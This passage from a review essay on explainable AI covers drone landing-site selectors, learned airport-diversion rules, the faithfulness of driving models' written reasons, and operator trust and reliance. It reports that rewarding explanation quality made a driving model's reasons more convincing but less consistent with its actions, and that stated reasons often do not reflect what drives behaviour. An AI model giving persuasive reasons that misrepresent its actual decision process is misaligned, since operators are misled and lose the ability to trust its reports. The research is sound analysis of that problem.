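where $I_T(v)$ is 1 if the region passed and 0 if it failed, each $b_{m,k}$ is a feature between 0 and 1, and each $\omega_{m,k}$ is that feature's weight. The default mission gives most weight to safety margins. An emergency landing favours ground close to the drone, and a rescue favours ground close to the person who needs help.

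Garmin's patented method can still pick the least bad runway, whereas NeuroSymLand gives every region that fails the check a score of zero.

The check can reject good sites because of brief errors. If a good site had a 5% chance of a false hazard in each frame, independently of the others, it would fail a ten-frame check 40% of the time. A bad site can still pass if the network mislabels the ground in the same way in every frame.

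### From a detected person to a rejected site

Qian and colleagues tested the system on a simulated skateboard park with a pedestrian near the paved ground. The rule about people applied in nine frames, with an average weight of 0.89. The weight is the product of the probabilities of the facts the rule used. The following probabilities are invented, but they give the same result.

1. The network labels region x as paved area (0.98) and region y as a person (0.95).
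2. The code measures the distance between them and gives "x is near y" a probability of 0.96.
3. The rule multiplies the three numbers: $0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \approx 0.89$.
4. This is above the threshold, so the software marks x as hazardous and x fails the check over several frames.
5. $I_T(x)$ is 0, so x scores zero, however large or flat it is.

The software records the rule it applied and the facts that triggered it. This trace is faithful to the decision rules because the program used the same steps to reject the site. It also shows engineers what to change. To keep the drone farther from people, for example, they can increase the distance that counts as "near" without retraining the network. Across the scene, the obstacle and wall rules each applied in four frames, a vegetation rule applied in one, and the other listed rules never applied.

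The weight of 0.89 could easily mislead an operator because it measures the software's confidence in the facts, not how dangerous the site is. If the network had given the person a probability of only 0.40, the weight would have been 0.38, and with a threshold of 0.5 the drone could have landed beside them. Qian and colleagues set the thresholds using simulations and expert review. It would make sense to use a much lower threshold for people than for trees.

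### Simulated landings and hardware trials

Qian and colleagues compared NeuroSymLand with four other systems in 72 scenarios in a flight simulator. SafeUAV is a small network that marks safe ground. PEACE does the same with a larger model that finds objects from text descriptions. SegOpticalFlow scores sites by how the image appears to move between frames, and LLMExplain is a language model that can interpret images. The team also tested a version of NeuroSymLand with simpler, hand-written rules that ignore probabilities. A chosen site counted as a success if it was inside an area people had marked as safe.

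| System | Scenarios with a choice | Successes | Median distance to nearest obstacle (pixels) | Distance at the 20th percentile (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 72 | 61 | 119.6 | 28.0 |
| NeuroSymLand, simpler rules | 71 | 58 | 104.6 | 41.4 |
| PEACE | 72 | 57 | 84.4 | 42.4 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 63 | 53 | 159.4 | 51.2 |
| SafeUAV | 72 | 47 | 74.5 | 18.4 |
| LLMExplain | 72 | 37 | 52.0 | 13.0 |

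NeuroSymLand succeeded in the most scenarios, but its lead of four over PEACE is too small to be conclusive. Even if it succeeded everywhere PEACE did, two equally good systems that differed in four scenarios would split them four to none one time in eight. The comparison may also be unfair to PEACE and SafeUAV, which mark whole areas as safe. The researchers turned each result into a landing point by taking the centre of the largest area. If that area curves around a fountain, for example, its centre could be in the water.

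SegOpticalFlow kept farther from obstacles than NeuroSymLand did. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because it made no choice in nine scenarios, which were probably the crowded ones. When it did choose, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 85% for NeuroSymLand. Making no choice may be better than a bad landing if the drone has enough battery to look elsewhere, but a system that always picks a site is more useful if the drone has to land immediately. NeuroSymLand's margins were sometimes narrow, with a fifth of its distances from obstacles at 28 pixels or less. The equivalent cutoff was higher for the version with simpler rules.

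These results give some support to Rudin's view that readable rules need not reduce accuracy. However, the systems compared here differ in how they interpret the image as well as in how they decide. A more direct test would be to give the same scene graphs to the rules and to an unreadable network.

Neither study flew a real drone, but Qian and colleagues timed their software on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suitable for a drone. They ran it 100 times on recorded images from the simulator. Each frame took about 1.04 seconds, including 557 milliseconds to build the scene graph, 424 to label the image and 20 to apply the rules. SafeUAV needed about 125 milliseconds in total. One update a second may be enough before a landing, as Qian and colleagues suggest, but a ten-frame check would then take around ten seconds.

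The researchers judged how understandable the system was by examining the skateboard park themselves, without involving any drone controllers. The experts who helped refine the rules read explanations, but the team didn't test whether the experts understood them or made better decisions with them. The evidence shows that the system produces traces, but it doesn't show that an operator could use one during a landing.

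### Learned rules for choosing an airport

Rules can also be learned. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which is meant to use AI and flight data to recommend actions to airline pilots, including where to divert. As part of that work, *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares two kinds of learned rules with a neural network.

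The data came from an online survey of 46 participants, aimed at pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. The survey had 12 scenarios, each with three airports to rank by preference. Seven factors described each airport, including its distance, the crosswind, the fuel remaining and how much runway would be left after braking. The aircraft was fully working in every scenario, so the survey covered diversions in general rather than those caused by cabin smoke or engine failure.

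The rules came from a learning classifier system, which maintains a population of if-then rules and improves it by a process modelled on evolution. Rules that predict well survive and produce altered copies, and poor ones disappear. In the version with threshold rules, a rule applies if every input $x_i$ lies between a lower and an upper limit:

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

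A person can read a rule such as "if the crosswind is below 15 knots and at least 400 metres of runway remain, choose this airport".

In the other version, a rule applies if the inputs fall inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with centre $\mu$ and a shape set by the matrix $A$:

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}A^{-1}(x-\mu) \le 1.$$

An ellipsoid can represent trade-offs between inputs. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are how far the crosswind and the spare runway are above their central values, and the rule applies if $u^2 + v^2 - 1.6uv \le 1$. The rule applies to a strong crosswind with plenty of spare runway ($u = 1$, $v = 1$), which gives 0.4, but not to the same crosswind with little spare runway ($u = 1$, $v = -1$), which gives 3.6. A pilot could follow this with two inputs, but the study used 21, seven for each airport, so each ellipsoid has 210 possible pairwise trade-offs.

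| Model | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid rules | 86.3% | Difficult, according to the study |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No readable rules |
| Threshold rules | 78.3% | Each rule is a list of limits |

The most accurate rules were therefore not the most readable. Quintero Guzman and colleagues still consider the ellipsoid rules the best compromise and much more transparent than the network. They base this on the form of the rules, having left testing with pilots to later work. The threshold rules are eight percentage points less accurate than the ellipsoid rules. This may be evidence against Rudin, depending on what the accuracy figures measure.

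### What labels from 12 scenarios can show

Twelve scenarios are too few to train a network, so the researchers expanded them to 7,140. This is exactly the number of ways to choose three airports from the 36 in the survey:

$$\frac{36 \times 35 \times 34}{6} = 7{,}140.$$

The new scenarios therefore appear to be every possible combination of the original airports. No pilot ranked the new combinations. For each one, the software found the most similar original scenario and calculated the airports' scores from the survey's scores for that scenario, giving more weight to closer matches. These scores determined which airport counted as the correct choice.

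The 86.3% accuracy is therefore how often the rules agreed with this formula, not with pilots. The formula itself would score 100%, and it is also readable, because its justification for a choice is a similar scenario that pilots had ranked.

The test was also easy in one respect, because the models had almost certainly seen every airport in it hundreds of times during training. The researchers divided the scenarios at random, with 70% for training and 20% for testing, and each airport appears in 595 of the 7,140 combinations. A harder test would leave out all three airports from one survey scenario, train the models on the rest, and compare their choice with the pilots' own ranking. Repeating this for all 12 scenarios would give only 12 results, but each would compare the models directly with pilots.

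The labelling method may have favoured the ellipsoids because it measures distances between airports' features, and an ellipsoid rule also measures distance, from a central point. A model with threshold rules uses separate limits and may need many more rules to reproduce the same pattern. A different model might do better on labels from real pilots, especially if pilots think in limits such as a maximum crosswind.

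The study shows that these methods run on data of this form and that the ellipsoid rules reproduced the formula best, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy an airline would lose by choosing readable rules. The researchers also didn't test a simple weighted sum like Garmin's, an obvious readable alternative.

### Correct rules, wrong facts

A rule trace starts from facts that the rules take as given, so every step can be valid even when those facts are wrong. In one of NeuroSymLand's failures, the network labelled a group of pipes as paved area and the real paving as gravel. From those labels, the rules could conclude that the pipes were landable, with no person or obstacle nearby, and the drone would land on them.

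In 2025, Qian and colleagues attributed all 11 of NeuroSymLand's failures to errors of this kind, but in 2026 they attributed only most of them to such errors. The system chose a site in all 72 scenarios, so it would have had a trace for the bad choices as well as the good ones. A low probability for "paved area" might give a warning, but a network can be confidently wrong, as Moghe and Zanetti's lunar hazard network was.

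The airport rules have the same weakness even though they don't use a camera. One of their inputs is a single number that summarises the runway's condition and the aircraft's expected performance on it. If that number came from a report made before the runway iced over, the explanation would be faithful to the rule but would wrongly list good landing performance as a reason to land there.

NeuroSymLand's scene graph at least makes such errors easier to find, because its facts have readable names. A controller who sees "paved area" drawn over a live picture of pipes can reject the site without understanding the rules or the network. The controller needs a clear picture and a few seconds to look at it. A second sensor, such as lidar, could do some of this checking automatically by testing whether the supposed paving is flat. Finding out why the network confused pipes with paving still requires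 the post-hoc methods, with all their limitations.

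## Reasons stated in words by the model itself

Some learned models write a reason for their own choice in ordinary language, which an operator can read faster than a heat map or a table of Shapley values. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A vision-language-action model also outputs an action for a vehicle or robot, such as a path to follow for the next few seconds. Researchers have tested these written reasons mostly in models that drive cars.

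### Before or after the decision

These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. A reason can therefore influence a decision only if the model writes the reason first. In the table, $x$ is the sensor data, $r$ the written reason and $a$ the action.

| Design | Steps | Influence of the text on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first | $r$ from $x$, then $a$ from $x$ and $r$ | Possible, but not guaranteed |
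| Action first | $a$ from $x$, then $r$ from $x$ and $a$ | None |
| Separate caption first | A second model writes $r$ from $x$, then $a$ from $r$ | All the image information passes through the text |

*See&Say* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a delivery drone can safely drop a package. Its prompt asks a vision-language model to fill in a form that puts the safe-or-unsafe verdict before the reasoning. If the model fills in the form in that order, the written reasoning can't influence the verdict. Swapping the two fields would at least make that possible.

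In *LLM-Land* (2025), a separate captioning model describes the camera image, and a language model then works with a conventional planner to choose the landing actions. If the language model receives only the caption, a pond missing from the caption can't affect its choice. The caption is then a reliable record of the scene information the language model received, but it doesn't explain how the model used that information.

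In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), a driving model drafts a plan, writes out its reasoning about whether the plan is good, and revises the plan before the car moves. Engineers can easily check whether anything changed by comparing the draft with the final plan.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a reason before it plans a path. A vision-language model receives images from two forward cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian at a crossing. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which describe about six seconds of driving. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, including 70 to write the reason.

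According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to everything the vision-language model has stored about the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the written reason. It could therefore compute the whole path from the images without using the written reason.

The model learned from explanations of recorded human driving. An early dataset, BDD-X (2018), contained a small number of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. NVIDIA found that later, larger datasets often gave vague or irrelevant reasons, such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened after the decision. For each of its own 700,000 video segments, NVIDIA had labellers choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Models such as GPT-5 did most of the labelling.

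The human labellers and GPT-5 inferred the driver's reason from the video without knowing the actual one. Training on these labels therefore teaches a model to write what an observer would consider a good reason for a human driver's action, which is a different skill from reporting its own computation.

After the model learned to imitate the labelled examples, NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning. One reward came from another AI model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A consistency reward was 1 if the reason matched the path and 0 if it didn't. To calculate it, a program converted the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and compared the two using fixed rules. Other rewards covered the quality and safety of the path.

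Learning to give reasons seemed to improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained on paths alone. But the improvement could come from what the model learned during training, so it doesn't show that the sentence written for a particular scene affected the path predicted there.

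### Agreement between the reason and the path

NVIDIA measured the effect of the rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Grade of the reasons (0–5) | Reason matches path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons became more convincing but matched the car's behaviour less often. A developer who used people's ratings to improve a drone's explanations could easily get the same result.

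The rise to 0.85 is encouraging, but NVIDIA had trained the model on much the same measure. The program also gave a 0 to any reason it couldn't interpret, so some of the gain may come from more standard wording. Some agreement would also happen by chance. If a model's text and its path each meant "keep speed" in 80% of scenes and "slow down" in the rest, independently of each other, they would agree $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time.

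In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure that avoids much of this problem. They took the scenes in which a model's reason mentioned going left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

| Model | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 |
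| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, but Alpamayo-1.5, a later model, was also trained with reinforcement learning and did no better.

The measure may be unfair to them, though, because many of their reasons concern a "nudge", which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift to give an obstacle more room. A car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, and if the road bends to the right, the car's path will end on the right. I think a fairer test would compare the path with the centre of the lane.

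AutoVLA's stated reasons may agree closely with its driving because both respond to the same inputs, which include a driving instruction as well as images. If the instruction is to turn left, it can lead the model both to write "left" and to steer left, even if the path doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A red light can likewise produce both the words "stopping for the red light" and the braking.

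Agreement is therefore not the same as faithfulness, which requires the reason to match what determined the output. Papers use these terms differently. *Do What You Say* (2025), for instance, defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome, which is a lack of agreement. Comparing a reason with the action can show that the reason is wrong about the action, but not that it is right about the cause.

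### Changing the reason

A more direct test is to edit the reason before the model computes its path, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler, negated the decision with a fixed template, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or inserted a decision from another scene.

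A path may shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = d(\text{edited reason}) - d(\text{paraphrased reason}),$$

where $d$ is the average distance in metres between the new path and the original one. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

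| Model | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | From another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (first dataset) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Giving AutoVLA a decision from another scene moved its path about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. Yet AutoVLA's stated direction matched its path in 187 of 202 scenes, so a model's stated reasons can usually match its path even when the path depends very weakly on their content.

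Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. But deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the reasons the model writes seem to add little to what the action expert already gets from the images.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the largest effect of changing a reason's meaning was only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison probably understates the connection, since blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while a car that fully followed an edit from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move only a metre or two. But the distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

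A weak dependence on the text can also improve safety. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, the car should ignore the edit. This makes the original sentence a poor explanation of why the car stopped, but a developer can't fix that simply by training for the strongest possible response to the text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. The test used only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' results deserve more weight. The main experiment tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have moved off if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% expected by chance. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, though answers the software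 couldn't interpret were counted as wrong.

The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the error in their predicted paths (−0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show whether an individual model's reasons influence the path it predicts.

### Removing the object from the picture

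Manalu and colleagues also took an object named in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from every camera frame along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as still present or relevant. This result is useful to operators because it suggests that the models don't write about the named objects from habit.

The new path didn't always follow the new reason, however. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original stated reason for nudging right was a truck on the left. With the truck gone, its stated plan was to nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't count how often this happened.

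A drone controller could treat a stated reason as a claim about the scene and check it against the video. Using it to predict the drone's behaviour would be riskier. A reason such as "Avoiding the car park because of the people" doesn't guarantee that the drone would use the car park once the people had left.

### Where the words matter more

In some robots, the written reasoning has a large effect on what the robot does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot and writes out its reasoning before it acts. Swapping the objects named in the instruction made the robot fail more often. The researchers then kept the swapped instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the correct one, which recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

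The effect appeared mostly in tasks where only the language specified the goal. This may explain why the results differ from those in driving, where the images already show most of what the model needs. If the same holds for drones, a stated reason is more likely to matter when it concerns the mission ("land near the injured walker") than when it concerns the ground ("the grass is flat"), which the camera already shows.

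*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses another test, stopping the reasoning partway and making the robot act at once. If the action is the same as it would be after the full reasoning, the remaining steps probably didn't matter. The paper also tries letting the robot act while it is still writing its reasoning. This saved time, but the actions generally depended less on the reasoning. A drone that has to react quickly might face the same trade-off.

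Training may strengthen the connection. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reasons that fitted the scene and followed logically from step to step. The trained model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare changes in artificial test scenes. The reward still depends on the text rather than the computation behind it, so it encourages faithfulness only indirectly.

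Research on language models in general is similarly mixed. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) found that tiny changes to a question could severely degrade a model's written reasoning without changing its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews studies that planted hints in questions. Models trained to reason were more likely than other models to mention hints that had influenced them, but they still often left them out. The review also concludes that written reasoning is more informative when a task requires working through steps. Comparing the fuel needed to reach three airports may be such a task, while recognising a lawn probably isn't.

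### A small language model choosing landing sites

The drone comparison in the previous section included one system of this kind, LLMExplain. It uses Phi-3.5-Vision, a small vision-language model that Microsoft released in 2024, to recommend a landing point and give a reason for it. It chose a safe point in only 37 of the 72 scenarios, the fewest of any system tested, so in the other 35 a controller could have read a fluent reason for landing somewhere unsafe.

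Qian and colleagues point out that LLMExplain's reasons are not tied to measured facts about the scene. If it describes a site as well clear of people, no distance has been calculated that anyone could check, whereas NeuroSymLand records the facts its rules used.

This result is weak evidence of what larger models can do. Phi-3.5-Vision is a general-purpose model, and much more capable ones have appeared since 2024. The test also required an exact point in the image, so a model could have identified the safe lawn and still placed the point badly. Size helps in driving, where NVIDIA found that a version with 7 billion parameters had 11% less error in its paths than one with 0.5 billion.

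Larger models are harder to run on a drone, though. Even LLMExplain ran out of memory on the small drone computer that Qian and colleagues used for timing. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) fits a compressed model with 2 billion parameters on board a drone by using it only to pick out the region of the image that contains a named object. Other software plans the flight. A drone could instead send its pictures to a large model on the ground, but it would lose access to that model if the radio link failed.

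The comparison scored only the landing points, so even a larger model that chose safe points in all 72 scenarios wouldn't have shown that its reasons were faithful. To test that, researchers would also have to edit the reasons, for example by changing "no one is nearby" to "a child is on the grass", and see whether the model picked a different site.

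## Trust, reliance and acceptance, and how to measure them

A faithful explanation can still lead an operator to a worse decision, for example by taking too long to read or making the operator less watchful. Testing whether explanations help therefore requires studying people as well as models. Human-factors researchers were studying operators long before drones carried neural networks, and they distinguish an operator's opinion of a system from how the operator uses it.

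### Attitudes and actions

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a recommendation, checking it or rejecting it. In this account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but circumstances also affect whether people act on that intention. A controller may trust a drone's site finder but choose a site by eye because that is quicker, or distrust it but follow it when fog hides the ground.

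Acceptance is a less precise term. Lee and See use it in passing to mean people's readiness to take up a technology, which is a decision about the whole system. Researchers also talk about accepting a single recommendation, which is a form of reliance. A company can accept a drone in the first sense while its controllers reject half of the landing sites it picks.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose a hazard detector is right 99% of the time over grass and 70% over snow. If most flights are over grass, a controller who assumes it is right 95% of the time everywhere may be well calibrated on average but will trust it far too much over snow. An explanation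 could correct this by mentioning the snow, but not by giving a general assurance that the detector is accurate.

Parasuraman and Riley named the two main failures in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The crew didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

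Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the danger is. For example, a drone might make 1,000 approaches, 10 of them towards a real hazard. If its alarm detects 95% of hazards and goes off wrongly on 5% of clear approaches, it will give 9.5 correct alarms on average and 49.5 false ones. Because about five in six alarms are false, experience can teach a controller to ignore them even though the detector is fairly accurate.

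### One hundred recommendations

Trust and agreement can rise while decisions get worse. In an invented example, a system recommends 100 landing sites, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Adding explanations raises the operator's acceptance rate from 95% to 99% for the right recommendations and from 40% to 90% for the wrong ones.

| Average result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
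| Right sites accepted | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Right sites rejected | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong sites accepted | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong sites rejected | 6 | 1 |
| Agreement with the system | 89.5% | 98.1% |

The operator now agrees with the system almost every time and would probably report trusting it more. But the operator also accepts more than twice as many wrong sites, and total correct responses have fallen from 91.5 to 90.1.

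Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how much harm each error does. If accepting a wrong site is $k$ times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm is $4k + 4.5$ without explanations and $9k + 0.9$ with them. The explanations reduce the harm only if $k$ is below 0.72. In most landings $k$ is far above 1, since landing at a bad site can destroy the vehicle or injure someone.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general tendency to say yes. Its usual measure of that ability is

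$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Here $d'$ falls from 1.90 to 1.04. The explanations made the operator more willing to say yes and worse at telling when to.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, applies this theory to operators and automation. It includes an outcome missing from the table above, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but then makes a different wrong choice. For example, a drone controller might correctly reject advice to land on a pond, then steer the drone into power lines. A test of explanations should therefore record where the vehicle ends up as well as whether the operator rejected the advice.

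### Questionnaires, checking and agreement

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which is a reasonable way to learn about an attitude but a poor way to predict behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that used a scale of complacency towards automation, meant to identify people who would miss its failures. Yet people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

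An experimenter can record an operator's checking behaviour before a decision, such as whether a controller zooms in on a site, looks at the lidar map or consults a weather report. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of sources an operator consults from whether the operator then follows the advice. They call the first "reliance" and the second "compliance", a narrower use of "reliance" than Lee and See's. One controller may check three sources and still follow the drone's advice nearly every time, while another checks none and often rejects it. An explanation that puts the relevant evidence on one screen may make other checks unnecessary, so less checking isn't necessarily a bad sign.

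Agreement rates are easy to collect, but they count acceptance of right and wrong advice together, as in the example of the 100 recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). It criticizes the switch rate, which is how often people change their minds after seeing the advice, for the same flaw as agreement rates.

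Even the accuracy of the final decisions can be ambiguous. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team can gain accuracy either by adopting correct advice more often or by getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In the invented case, an operator who accepted 98% of right sites and 40% of wrong ones would respond correctly 94.2 times in 100, and so would one who accepted 95% of right sites and 13% of wrong ones. Of every 100 sites, the first operator would accept 4 wrong ones and the second 1.3.

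There is also the question of whether the advice changed anything. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (20 of the 22) ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them revise. This makes two measures possible, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong choice to right advice}}{\text{all cases of a wrong first choice and right advice}}$$

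$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right choices kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases of a right first choice and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the operator without explanations had already picked the recommended site in 70 of the 90 cases where the recommendation was right. Accepting the recommendation in those 70 cases required no trust. In the other 20, the operator switched to the recommended site 15.5 times on average, so relative AI reliance was 78%, lower than the 95% acceptance rate. If the operator's first choice was right in 8 of the 10 cases where the recommendation was wrong, and the operator kept that choice in 6 of those 8, relative self-reliance was 75%.

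These measures suit a simulator better than a real emergency. A controller whose drone has eight seconds of battery left can't choose a site before seeing the drone's choice, and choosing first may change how people treat the advice. The measures also score every site as right or wrong, whereas a real choice is often between an adequate site and a slightly better one.

### What the system is doing, why, and what comes next

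In human-factors research, transparency is how well a display lets an operator understand what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Chen and colleagues based their model of transparency on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. The model has three levels, illustrated here with an invented drone display.

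| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Motor fault. Landing at site B." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Site A is smoother, but B is closer." |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Touchdown in 40 seconds with 6% battery. Near tie with A." |

Most explainable AI methods, including attributions and rule traces, provide level 2 information. Chen and colleagues don't treat each level as dependent on the one below. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Reasons take time to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display shows more. To limit this, they suggest having the software calculate the chance of success for the operator and combine the information in one picture.

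They also state explicitly that greater transparency shouldn't be expected to increase trust. If a display shows that a system is unreliable, trust ought to fall. A manufacturer that judges its explanations by whether trust rises would count that as a failure, even though the display worked as intended.

The model's developers tested it in simulations of a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers and of a planner for several unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that operators performed better as the systems became more transparent. But adding levels changes several things at once, so an improvement may come mostly from the prediction at level 3 and very little from the reasons at level 2.

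### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

The largest synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people and AI working together in general. It reports effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People with AI help did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. A separate meta-analysis, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also found that explanations added no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction.

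Who was better at the task did matter. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, an explanation may help a controller who can recognise bad ground in a camera image but do little for one who can't.

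The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the averages hide a great deal. Some experiments point clearly towards over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that, in a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, as in the invented case. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites another study in which explanations based on examples or rules also increased reliance on wrong advice. One reason the paper gives is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and stop examining the advice.

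Fluent text may be especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their logic or accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Under-reliance is sometimes a larger problem than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that they missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from it and were misled on 1.7%. It also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common overall. An explanation that raises acceptance could help operators who reject too much good advice. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

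### When over-reliance shrinks

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people over-rely on AI when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), their five studies support this by showing that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when good performance earned a reward.

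One of the five studies compared several kinds of explanation. Over-reliance was almost the same with a written explanation as with a prediction alone, but the most salient kind of explanation reduced it sharply. The estimated reduction was 41.7 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 153.8. The study was also exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses, so it supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

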